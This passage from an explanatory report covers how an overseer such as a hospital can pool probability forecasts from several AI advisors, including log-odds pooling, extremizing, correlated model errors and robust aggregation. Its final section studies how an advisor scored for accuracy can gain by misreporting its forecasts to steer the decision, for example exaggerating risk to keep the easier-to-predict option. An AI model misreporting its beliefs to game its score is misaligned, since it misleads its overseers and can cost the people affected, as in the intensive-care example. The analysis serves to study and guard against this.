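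The pooled probability of serious failure has risen from 0.067 to 0.098, so the hospital would now keep the old software. The advisors disagree about the staff, which lowers the geometric means for both kinds of success and leaves a larger share for failure. A hospital that uses this rule should fix the list of outcomes before it sees any forecasts. The average gives 0.12 with either list.

#### Independence and vetoes

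Neither rule preserves independence. The earlier example of the server outage and the staff shortage showed this for the average, and Dietrich and List report that the same is true of geometric pooling and multiplied odds. They doubt that preserving independence is always worthwhile, since two events may look independent to every advisor by coincidence. When the independence reflects a shared view of the causes, an overseer can pool the probabilities of the basic events first, as in that example. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2014) develops this into a general method.

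A more practical danger is that one advisor can veto the others. If A reports a probability of exactly 0, its log-odds are minus infinity, and the log-odds average is 0 whatever B and C report. If another advisor also reports exactly 1, the formula is undefined. Rejecting forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 only partly solves the problem. If A reported 0.0001, the log-odds average would fall from 0.067 to 0.012, but the ordinary average only from 0.12 to 0.113. One overconfident advisor can therefore hide another's serious warning. An overseer who uses log-odds could set a floor, such as 0.01, and require strong evidence for anything lower.

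#### Which rule fits the hospital?

Dietrich and List conclude that the right rule depends on what the advisors know. They recommend geometric pooling if all the advisors have the same information, and multiplying the odds if each has different information. They think averaging can be defended as a fair procedure, but not as a good way of using evidence.

The hospital's advisors disagree because A expects the launch to behave like a routine update, while C expects it to behave like the replacement of a whole booking system. These are alternative cases, for which Tammet and colleagues show that the ordinary average is correct. The weights should then be the probabilities of the cases, and the hospital should keep the old software if it thinks there is more than about a 23 percent chance that C has the right comparison. The Bayesian combination also supports keeping it, but the hospital should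 give that little weight, since its advisors neither started from a common base rate nor have separate evidence. Dietrich and List's standard would instead have the hospital use the log-odds average and deploy, because its advisors have by now read the same documents, but their argument relies on the updating property rather than on the reason for the disagreement.

### When to push the result further

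Forecasters often extremize a pooled probability, which means moving it further from 0.5. The usual method is to multiply the average log-odds by a number γ greater than 1:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = γ × (average log-odds).

With γ = 1.5, the hospital's average of −2.64 becomes −3.96, and the probability falls from 0.067 to 0.019.

Several people with different evidence know more together than any of them knows alone. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who all give an event a probability of 0.9. If each has separate evidence that raised the probability from a much lower starting point, the panel's probability should be above 0.9. Three such experts who had started from even odds would have combined odds of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, or a probability of 0.999. If they all read the same report, their agreement adds no evidence and the panel's probability should stay at 0.9.

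*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the research behind extremizing. Baron and colleagues (2014) argued that extremizing pooled forecasts may help because forecasters hold partly independent information and because the probability scale compresses their forecasts. Satopää and colleagues later related the right amount of extremizing to how much the forecasters' information differs. Tammet and colleagues note that extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

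Extremizing makes the combined forecast worse when the individual forecasts rest on the same evidence. Suppose the hospital runs A ten times, gets 0.02 each time, and treats the ten answers as independent evidence from a base rate of 0.05. The combined probability of failure would be about 4 in a million, because the calculation counts A's evidence ten times. The hospital recorded its advisors' forecasts before and after they shared their documents. Some extremizing may suit the earlier forecasts, but not the later ones.

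For rare events, there is also a question of direction. The formula above moves probabilities away from 0.5, as does the final correction in the AIA Forecaster. But if most launches succeed, an advisor without any evidence would say 0.05, not 0.5. New evidence should therefore move the forecast away from 0.05:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + γ × (average log-odds − b),

where b is the log-odds of the base rate, here −2.94. The hospital's log-odds average of 0.067 is slightly above the base rate, so this version pushes it up instead of down. With γ = 3 it reproduces the Bayesian combination, 0.116, and the decision changes from deploying to keeping at a γ of about 2.1. In the earlier example of scattered facts, where three forecasts of 0.06 combined to 0.36, the ordinary method would have lowered the estimate and concealed the danger. An overseer who is worried about rare harms should not copy a correction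 designed for questions where yes and no are about equally likely.

### Douven's test of pooling rules on language models

An overseer with many past forecasts can use them, along with their outcomes, to choose the formula. Ideally, the hospital would know how often its advisors give this exact combination of forecasts before launches that fail and how often before launches that work, and could then apply Bayes' rule. Dietrich and List call this supra-Bayesian pooling and doubt that anyone could supply such a detailed model. In practice, researchers fit a simpler formula to past results.

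In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) compared such formulas with the standard rules. He asked 15 language models for probabilities on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models, which could not search the internet, ranged from small ones that run on a personal computer to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

Some models could have seen the answers to the older questions in training, a problem known as contamination. Douven therefore tested the pooling rules on the 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, by which time every model's training data had ended. He fitted the learned formulas to 160 older questions.

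| Method | Brier score on the 94 clean questions (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Formula using two models | 0.243 |
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Average | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |
| Log-odds average | above 0.343 |

The log-odds average did worse than the median. It scored 0.360 when Douven applied it to the ten large cloud models alone, and 0.378 for the five small local ones. An overseer who ignored the models and always answered 0.5 would have scored 0.25 whatever happened, which is much better than any of the three standard rules did.

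The average was no better than chance at separating events that happened from those that did not. In random pairs with one of each, it was higher for the event that happened 49.8 percent of the time. Confident forecasts that don't separate the two score badly, and moving them further from 0.5 makes their scores worse. This probably explains why the log-odds average, which tends to be more extreme than the ordinary average, came last.

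Logistic regression multiplies each model's probability by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum back into a probability. Its Brier score was 23 percent lower than the average's, but it beat the average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so most of its gain came from a minority of questions where it was much more accurate. The neural network beat the average on 62 questions, but its overall improvement was smaller.

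#### What the learned weights reflect

Douven argues that the learned formulas work by exploiting differences in the models' errors. The size of a model's weight in the regression correlated at 0.48 with how independent its errors were from the other models', and at −0.08 with its accuracy ranking. With only 15 models, even the first correlation could be due to chance.

Part of the improvement may simply come from caution. The two-model formula subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and applies the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to the difference. The difference must lie between −1 and 1, so the result always falls between 0.27 and 0.73. The formula therefore cannot make a confident forecast, which is a large advantage when the alternatives are confident and wrong. Its score is also slightly inflated, because Douven derived the formula from a set of questions that included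 48 of the 94 clean ones. But caution cannot explain all of the improvement, because in the test with pairs of events, the logistic regression ranked them correctly 63 percent of the time and the neural network 66 percent.

Nine of the 15 models received negative weights in the regression, so the combined forecast went down when one of them gave a higher probability. This can make statistical sense if one model's bias helps correct another's. For the hospital, though, a negative weight on B would mean that a warning from B made deployment more likely. Dietrich and List give this kind of dependence as an example of something we would not normally want in a pooling rule. An overseer can prevent it by requiring every weight to be zero or more.

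#### How contamination changed the rankings

The average forecast of the small local models had a Brier score 35.8 percent worse than that of the large cloud models on a set of 208 questions that included the older ones, but only 8.9 percent worse on the clean questions. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from second place to ninth on the clean questions, while the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70 percent of the questions that resolved before its training data ended and 44 percent of those that resolved later.

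An overseer who set weights from the contaminated questions would have given models more weight for remembering answers. Douven's learned formulas had the same problem, because he fitted them to the 160 questions that some models might remember. He also warns that 94 questions are too few for the new ranking of the models to be reliable.

The prediction market was far more accurate than the models. Even when Douven used market prices from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, the market's Brier score on the 208 questions was 0.132, compared with 0.266 for the models' average. This shows that no standard pooling rule can make up for missing information. Current AI advisors are not necessarily as inaccurate, since the systems that now match superforecasters can look things up.

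### More recent methods

Peng and colleagues tested learned weights on a much larger set of forecasts. They sorted 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions, and tested whether two weaker forecasters together could match the strongest one. In 11 of the 16 groups, a weighted combination of at least one weaker pair matched the strongest forecaster, and in every group at least one came within 5 percent of its Brier score. Adding more models did not consistently help.

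Peng and colleagues also found that correcting each model's calibration could not generally explain the gain. This supports Douven's view that models can complement each other. But the study covered 1,121 pairs, about 70 per group, so some pairs may do well by luck. An overseer should therefore choose a pair using one set of questions and test it on another, as Metaculus did with its bots.

Learned weights are not always available or helpful. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three leading models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They combined the marks using an average, an average weighted by past accuracy, a median, and a rule based on each model's predictions of the others' marks. None of these methods reliably beat the best single model. All three models marked weak work too high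 and strong work too low, so combining their marks did not remove the error. Similarly, if A, B and C all underestimate rare failures, any weighted average of their forecasts will too. The hospital would have to compare the pooled forecasts with past results and correct them.

With three advisors and a few dozen relevant launches, a learned formula is likely to fit noise. The hospital should depart from the ordinary average only if doing so improves the Brier score on launches it did not use for fitting.

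### Should the overseer pool probabilities or recommendations?

Some advisors may offer only a recommendation, such as "deploy" or "keep". The obvious way to combine these is a vote, which can give more weight to more accurate advisors. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that if the advisors' errors are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for an advisor is the log-odds of its accuracy. An advisor that is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and one that is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, so one advisor of the first kind would outvote five of the second. If the advisors are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a simple majority is best.

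Measuring a model's accuracy requires questions with known answers. When there are none, Ai and colleagues estimate accuracy from how often the models agree with each other. Their methods beat majority voting on standard benchmarks and on data from a maternal health programme.

These weights are meant to produce the right answer as often as possible, but a failed deployment costs the hospital ten times as much as a missed success. A rule that is right 95 percent of the time could still lose money if all its errors were failed deployments.

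A recommendation also doesn't show how far the forecast is from the break-even point. C recommends keeping the old software whether its forecast is 0.10 or 0.30, but the average of the three forecasts is 0.053 in the first case, which favours deployment, and 0.12 in the second, which doesn't. Recommendations also depend on the payoffs, so the hospital must ask every advisor again if it revises its estimate of the harm.

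Votes on several linked questions can even contradict each other. Suppose the hospital should deploy only if the bookings will transfer safely and the staff will be ready:

| Advisor | Bookings safe? | Staff ready? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | deploy |
| B | yes | no | keep |
| C | no | yes | keep |
| Majority | yes | yes | keep |

The majority accepts both conditions for deployment but rejects deployment. According to Dietrich and List, the requirements that single out averaging as the way to combine probabilities typically allow yes-or-no judgements to be combined only by copying a single advisor.

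#### Learning from predictions and from recommendations

*Model Ensembling for Constrained Optimization*, by Globus Harris, Gupta and colleagues, presents one method for overseers who can see the advisors' predictions and another for those who see only their recommendations. Both are designed to improve the choice of action, not just the probabilities.

When predictions are visible, the overseer calculates how much each advisor expects to gain from the action it favours, and follows the advisor who expects the most. A expects +7.8 from deploying, B expects +5.6, and C, who would keep the old software, expects 0, so the hospital would follow A. It would deploy whenever any advisor favoured deploying. On its own, this rule would be reckless, because the advisor with the highest expectation has often made the largest optimistic error, even if every advisor is unbiased on average.

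The method therefore corrects each advisor's predictions in the cases where the overseer would follow that advisor. Suppose A was the most optimistic advisor in 50 past launches and gave an average forecast of 0.02, but 6 of the launches failed, a rate of 0.12. The hospital adds 0.10 to A's forecasts in such cases. This raises A's forecast for the new launch to 0.12 and lowers the expected value of deploying to −3.2. B is now the most optimistic, so the hospital must check B's record in the cases where B is the most optimistic. The hospital repeats this until no noticeable bias remains. The process must end because each correction reduces the squared error of the predictions.

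Once the corrections are complete, the expected gains are accurate on average. Following the highest one then does at least as well as always following any single corrected advisor, apart from a small error term. It can do better because different advisors may be best in different cases.

If the advisors give only recommendations, the overseer uses its own predictive model. It checks whether the model is accurate on average across the cases where an advisor gave a particular recommendation, such as those where A recommended deployment or those where C recommended against it. It corrects any bias it finds and acts on the corrected prediction. For example, if launches that C opposed have failed more often than the hospital predicted, the hospital treats C's objections as evidence and raises its forecast of failure when C objects. This guarantees, again apart from a small error, that the overseer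 does at least as well as any single advisor, but not the stronger result available when it can see the advisors' predictions.

An overseer should therefore ask for probabilities when it can, and otherwise treat bare recommendations as data for its own forecast. Both methods need many past cases that resemble the new one, because the guarantees hold only if future cases come from the same distribution. They also need the outcomes of actions the overseer rejected, which an investor can look up but the hospital never sees.

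## How much does agreement among AI advisors prove?

The log-odds average of 0.067 treats A, B and C as separate advisors. Suppose the hospital learns that A and B are the same model sold under two names, and that both relied on the same audit of the software. Their forecasts of 0.02 and 0.04 are then closer to one opinion than to two. If the hospital first averages A and B on the log-odds scale, it gets −3.53, a probability of 0.028. Averaging that with C's −0.85 gives −2.19, a probability of 0.101. The expected value of deploying falls from +2.7 to −1.1, so the hospital should keep the old software.

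Merging A and B raises C's weight from a third to a half. That is right if A and B always make the same error, but too much if their errors only tend to coincide. The correlation between their errors, r, measures this tendency. It is 0 if the errors show no tendency to rise and fall together, and 1 if they do so exactly. Suppose all three advisors make log-odds errors of the same typical size, and C's are unrelated to the others'. Giving C a weight of (1 + r)/(3 + r) then minimizes the expected squared error of the weighted average. Under these assumptions, the hospital should keep the old software if r is above about 0.69.

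### The effective number of advisors

Suppose n advisors make unbiased errors with the same variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The error of their average then has a variance of

v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

With m independent advisors, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of advisors:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten advisors whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as only 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent advisors. Adding more advisors hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is about 1.7.

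| Correlation of errors | 3 advisors | 10 advisors | 100 advisors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number also shows how far agreement should move a forecast. If the advisors are well calibrated and their errors follow a normal distribution, the effective number is the right multiplier γ for extremizing away from the base rate. Treating ten forecasts of 0.02 as independent evidence, with a base rate of 0.05, gave a combined probability of about 4 in a million. With a correlation of 0.6, the combined probability is about 0.012, so ten advisors who agree on 0.02 justify a forecast only a little lower than one advisor would.

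A related formula covers claims that are either true or false, such as "the new software stores bookings in the same format as the old". Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as two models both accepting a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

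Suppose two advisors each accept 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones. When one of them accepts a claim, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 9. If their errors are independent, acceptance by both raises the odds by a factor of 81. If their errors correlate at 0.6, the factor is only 13.5, because they both accept the same false claim 6.4 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. The second advisor's acceptance then raises the odds by a further factor of 1.5 instead of 9.

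### What researchers have measured

Several recent studies measured these correlations in language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts the other. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports the same calculation for 21 judges, using different models and prompts, that checked labels for e-commerce products.

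In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models the same search results on 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and asked them what had happened.

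| Study | Advisors | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kota | 3 models | 0.53 to 0.69 | 1.4 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.65 |

A majority vote of Kota's three models was right 82.9 percent of the time, barely more often than the best single model (82.4 percent). If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 91 percent of the time. Kohli's panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes.

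In both studies, agreement was still evidence that an answer was right. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9 percent of those, well above their overall accuracy. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99 percent of them. Kota's three models were unanimous and highly confident on 47 percent of questions, and right on 97.9 percent of those. An overseer can therefore trust unanimous advisors more than divided ones, but should not treat unanimity as near-proof.

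A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best advisor. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The vote still did much better than the average model, which scored about 75 percent, so it would have helped an overseer who did not know which model was best.

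Manrique and colleagues also report that on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the models collectively know the answers, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7 percent of the time.

The experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič shows why asking one model repeatedly adds so little. The model's answers to a question scatter randomly around a central value, but that value is usually wrong, and averaging removes only the scatter. Teams of 30 copies cut the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7 percent, whereas independent answers centred on the truth would have cut it by at least 74 percent. A's ten answers all fell between 0.01 and 0.05, which showed the hospital only that A was consistent.

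Debate made teams look far more certain but hardly improved their accuracy. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93 percent, while the error its members shared had not changed. This is another reason to record forecasts before any discussion.

These correlations all come from questions that already had answers when the models responded. Kota's questions came from a prediction market, but the models could read reports published up to a day after the market resolved, and Kota distinguishes this task from forecasting. The evidence on forecasts is less direct. The AIA Forecaster gained little from averaging repeated runs, and large teams of bots did worse than small ones in the Metaculus tournament. Both results are consistent with these correlations, but neither provides a figure the hospital could use or concerns the effects of an action.

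### When every advisor is wrong at once

The correlation between pairs of advisors does not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three advisors each give a wrong recommendation on 20 of 100 launches, and every pair is wrong together on 10. Two very different patterns fit these numbers:

| Pattern | Nobody wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
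| Errors coincide for all three | 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors coincide only in pairs | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Two patterns of error among three advisors can have the same pairwise correlation (0.375) and the same effective number of advisors (1.7). In one, errors coincide only in pairs, so a unanimous recommendation is always right, but the majority is wrong more often than any single advisor. In the other, errors coincide only for all three, and the majority is wrong half as often as a single advisor, but all three agree whenever it is wrong.

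Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 percent. The prediction was accurate for two models, but the gap grew as more were added, and for all 67 the actual rate was about 2.5 times the predicted one. Because this rate is based on only 17 problems, the true rate of joint failure could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

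The form of the question mattered too. At least one model in the test correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the answer options, there were 10 questions out of 79 that every model got wrong. Options give weak models a chance to guess right and show every model the right answer among the candidates. The hospital's question has no such list, so all its advisors could miss the same way the software could fail.

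An overseer who relies on unanimity should count how often all the advisors were wrong together in past cases. Even if that never happened in 130 cases, the true rate of joint failure could still be nearly 3 percent, which is small for scheduling software but far too high for an action that could cause a catastrophe.

### Does mixing model families help?

The usual advice for reducing shared errors is to consult models from different companies, on the assumption that their training data and methods differ. The evidence for this advice is mixed.

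Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and, as Chen reports, found that errors were more alike among models from the same provider and among more accurate models. Gorbett and colleagues cite both that study and Goel and colleagues (2025) for the finding that more capable models make more similar errors. If this trend continues, replacing every advisor with a more capable one will reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing advisors.

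*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, October 2026) challenges the advice most directly. It measured how much more often two models gave the same wrong answer than they would if their errors were independent. The excess was slightly larger for pairs with unrelated origins than for pairs that shared a lineage.

| Study | Measure | Related models | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
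| *SynthAVE* | Correlation | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed questions | Correlation | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Correlation | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Rozza and colleagues | Excess identical errors | 10.3 points | 11.6 points |

Rozza and colleagues tested only nine models, none with more than 3 billion parameters, so their result may not hold for the much larger models that an overseer would consult. Fortuna and Bertalanič, who also used fairly small models, found no clear difference between families either. In the Colombian benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like those of Gemini 3.1 Pro than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because two accurate models will often both be right and therefore agree.

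Even where mixing model families works, the advisors are not independent. With the correlations from *SynthAVE*, ten advisors from one family count as 1.7 independent advisors, and ten from different families count as 2.5. Gorbett and colleagues found that the lower correlation between families barely reduced false agreement. With one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activations, the rate of false agreement on false claims was 9.8 percent for pairs within a family and 8.9 percent for pairs across families. With another method, cross-family pairs did slightly worse (8.9 percent against 8.4).

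Their formula explains why. If two advisors each accept 10 percent of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces that share to 2.0 percent. An overseer should therefore choose advisors mainly for accuracy and use model family to decide between similarly accurate candidates.

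Chen's results support this order of priorities. Majority votes among three models of unequal quality were on average 2 to 10 points less accurate than the best of the three. When Chen matched the models for accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best model by about 2.7 points.

### Estimating and reducing the dependence

The hospital can estimate how its own advisors' errors correlate by comparing their forecasts with the results of past launches. For uncertain events, correlating the raw differences between forecast and outcome exaggerates the dependence. Suppose two advisors both forecast close to a true risk of 0.05, with small and unrelated mistakes. Whenever a launch fails, both are off by about 0.95, so their raw errors correlate almost perfectly. This chance variation adds the same amount to the expected Brier score of every weighted average, so it does not bias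 the choice between them. The hospital can therefore compare the past Brier scores of an average that weights A, B and C equally and one that counts A and B as a single advisor, and keep the effective number for quantities that depend less on chance.

Estimates from short records are also imprecise. With 40 cases, a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value between about 0.36 and 0.77, so ten advisors could be worth anywhere from 1.3 to 2.4 independent ones. With 400 test questions, the range for the correlation narrows to about 0.53 to 0.66. With so few launches, the hospital would do better to merge obvious duplicates than to fit a separate weight for each advisor. In Douven's experiment, the fitted weights were negative for most of the models.

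Some shared errors can be detected before any results are known. Gorbett and colleagues ask a model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is greater. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. Up to 37 percent of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 11 percent were. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. The hospital could ask each advisor in separate sessions whether the software will keep old bookings and whether it will lose them.

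Rozza and colleagues, like Ai and colleagues, estimated each model's reliability from its agreement with the others. Weighting the models this way gave 76.9 percent accuracy, compared with 63.0 percent for a simple majority and 75.0 percent for the best single model. But the method assumes the models err independently, and it treated eight answers from each of nine models as separate evidence. Its average confidence was 99.1 percent, well above its accuracy. An overseer could use such a method to rank advisors, but not to obtain a probability of failure.

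#### Varying the evidence

Using different models cannot correct an error in a document they all read. Several of the hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark depended on a document the models did not have or on a court ruling issued after their training. Models from any company would fail on such questions.

Suppose 40 percent of the variance in an advisor's errors comes from the documents it reads, 20 percent from biases specific to its model, 20 percent from biases that all models share, and 20 percent from chance. If these parts are independent, the correlation between two advisors' errors is the total share of the parts they have in common.

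| Ten advisors | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same documents | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Different models, same documents | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Same model, different documents | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Different models, different documents | 0.2 | 3.6 |

With these shares, changing the documents helps more than changing the model, and doing both helps most. The real shares are unknown because none of these studies gave its models different documents. The hospital could measure the audit's effect by asking A and B again without it. If both forecasts rise from below 0.05 to about 0.15, the audit caused most of their agreement, and checking it is more useful than consulting a fourth model.

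The hospital could give one advisor the vendor's failure records, another the reports from hospitals that already use the software, and a third the results of the trial copy for the first round of forecasts. Each forecast would then rest on separate evidence. The advisors can still read the complete file afterwards to find facts that someone missed.

### Deciding when the dependence is unknown

An overseer may know how reliable each advisor is but have no record of how their errors coincide. In that case, robust aggregation chooses the rule whose worst-case performance is best, across all the ways their errors could be related.

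de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, prove an exact result for choices like the hospital's. Suppose there are two possible states of the world and two actions. The decision-maker knows the payoffs, the prior probability of each state, and how often each source gives each signal in each state, but not how the sources' signals are related. Then no rule has a higher guaranteed expected payoff than using the best single source and ignoring the rest.

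Suppose 10 percent of launches like this one would fail badly, and an advisor "warns" when its forecast is above the break-even point. A fails to warn about 30 percent of bad launches and gives false alarms on 10 percent of good ones. C also misses 30 percent, but gives false alarms on 15 percent. Following A alone is worth

0.9 × 0.90 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.30 × 100 = 5.1.

The hospital might prefer to deploy only if neither advisor warns.

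| Rule | Value if errors are independent | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Follow A | +5.1 | +5.1 |
| Follow C | +4.7 | +4.7 |
| Deploy only if neither warns | +6.0 | +3.8 |

In the worst case, C misses the same bad launches as A, but its false alarms fall on different good launches. Listening to C then blocks more good launches without preventing any more failures. By the theorem, no way of combining the two warnings can guarantee more than 5.1. This holds even if the advisors coordinate, as long as each remains as accurate as it was in the past.

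When there are several decisions to make, using several sources can give a better result. de Oliveira and colleagues describe a doctor who can observe cough and fever and must decide on each of two treatments for patients who have either Covid or flu. Basing both decisions on the same symptom guarantees a payoff of 15, while basing each on the symptom that suits it better guarantees 17. Similarly, if the hospital also had to decide whether to hire extra booking staff, it might follow advisor A on the software and advisor C on the staff.

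If the advisors are equally good, the overseer can pick one at random and adopt its recommendation. *A Random Dictator Is All You Need*, by Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, shows that this also has the best guarantee. With enough advisors, it also minimizes the largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall compared with somebody who knows how the advisors' errors are related. A simple majority does much worse by this standard. In the earlier table, for example, following one of the three advisors is wrong on 20 launches under either pattern, while following the majority is wrong on 10 or 30, depending on the pattern.

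An overseer can guarantee much better decisions when the advisors' errors are known to be independent. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (Pan, Chen and Kong, 2023) considers an overseer who gets recommendations from two experts without knowing how accurate either one is, and measures regret as the loss in the probability of choosing correctly. Without assuming independence, no rule can guarantee regret below 0.5, and always following the first expert achieves 0.5. If the experts' evidence is independent once the true state is fixed, choosing at random whenever they disagree guarantees regret of at most 0.25.

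These guarantees are very conservative. In the hospital's example, ignoring C gives up 0.9 if the errors are independent. An overseer who has evidence about the dependence should use it, and even a record of the advisors' past predictions without the outcomes can help.

*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two perfectly calibrated weather forecasters. One predicts a 1/3 chance of rain for each day in the first two thirds of a period and 2/3 for the last third. The other predicts 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 for the rest. Because both are calibrated, it must rain on two thirds of the days in each of the first and last thirds. The first forecaster's 1/3 must also be right on average over the first two thirds, so it cannot rain at all in the middle third, which is when both forecasters say 1/3. Their agreement on 1/3 therefore proves that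 the chance of rain is zero.

This is consistent with the theorem about using only the best source, because Guo and colleagues let the decision-maker see how often each combination of forecasts occurs. The hospital could get the same information by having its advisors forecast several hundred launches and counting the combinations, without waiting to see how the launches turn out. It would still need good evidence that each advisor is calibrated, and real forecasts will seldom determine the answer as neatly as in the weather example.

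## Will advisors report honestly when their forecasts steer the decision?

The rules for weighting and pooling forecasts all assume that advisors report what they believe. Under a proper scoring rule, an advisor gets its best expected score by reporting honestly, but only if its forecast has no influence on what happens next. Forecasts do have that influence when an overseer acts on them.

Hudson illustrates the problem with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to any patient whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. Some patients have a 90 percent chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20 percent chance with extra care. No forecast can be accurate for them, because a forecast of 90 percent triggers extra care and only 20 percent die, while a forecast of 20 percent leads to ordinary care and 90 percent die. The advisor gets its best expected Brier score, 0.13, by forecasting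 exactly 70 percent, the highest forecast that does not trigger extra care. Any forecast that does trigger it scores at least 0.41 (lower is better). An advisor seeking the best score would therefore leave these patients with ordinary care, and 90 percent of them would die instead of 20 percent.

Researchers call this performative prediction because the forecast changes the outcome it describes. Forecasts of inflation and crime can also do this, by changing what consumers buy or where police patrol. The usual remedy is to ask for conditional predictions. The unit would ask for the risk with extra care and the risk without it, and honest answers of 20 percent with extra care and 90 percent without can both be true.

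But the unit can score only the forecast for the care it gives, and deaths under ordinary care are easier to predict. An honest forecast of 90 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for an honest forecast of 20 percent. The advisor therefore does better by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90 percent. The unit then gives ordinary care, so it never tests the false forecast.

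### One advisor, scored for accuracy

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm set out this conflict in 2010 with an example that Hudson retells. An overseer chooses between actions X and Y. The advisor knows that the probability of a good outcome is 0.5 under X and 0.25 under Y. It receives a log score, here without the minus sign, so scores closer to zero are better.

If the advisor is honest, the overseer takes X and the expected score is

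0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69.

If the advisor claims that X has only a 0.2 chance of a good outcome, and tells the truth about Y, the overseer takes Y. The expected score is then

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The lie improves the advisor's score and halves the overseer's chance of a good outcome.

The hospital has the same problem. Suppose B believes the risk of serious failure is 0.04 with the new software and 0.01 with the old. If B reports these figures, the hospital deploys the new software, and B's expected Brier score is 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038. If B instead reports 0.10 for the new software, the hospital keeps the old software, and B's expected score improves to 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.010, but the hospital misses out on an expected gain of 5.6. Familiar options are often easier to predict, so this incentive will often favour the status quo.

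Scoring advisors only when the hospital deploys the software would not help. If the scores are penalties, an advisor does best when the hospital never deploys, so it gains by exaggerating the risk. If the scores are rewards, such as 1 minus the Brier score, an advisor gains by getting the software deployed. C, which believes the risk is 0.30, would receive nothing for an honest warning but could expect about 0.75 for reporting 0.09.

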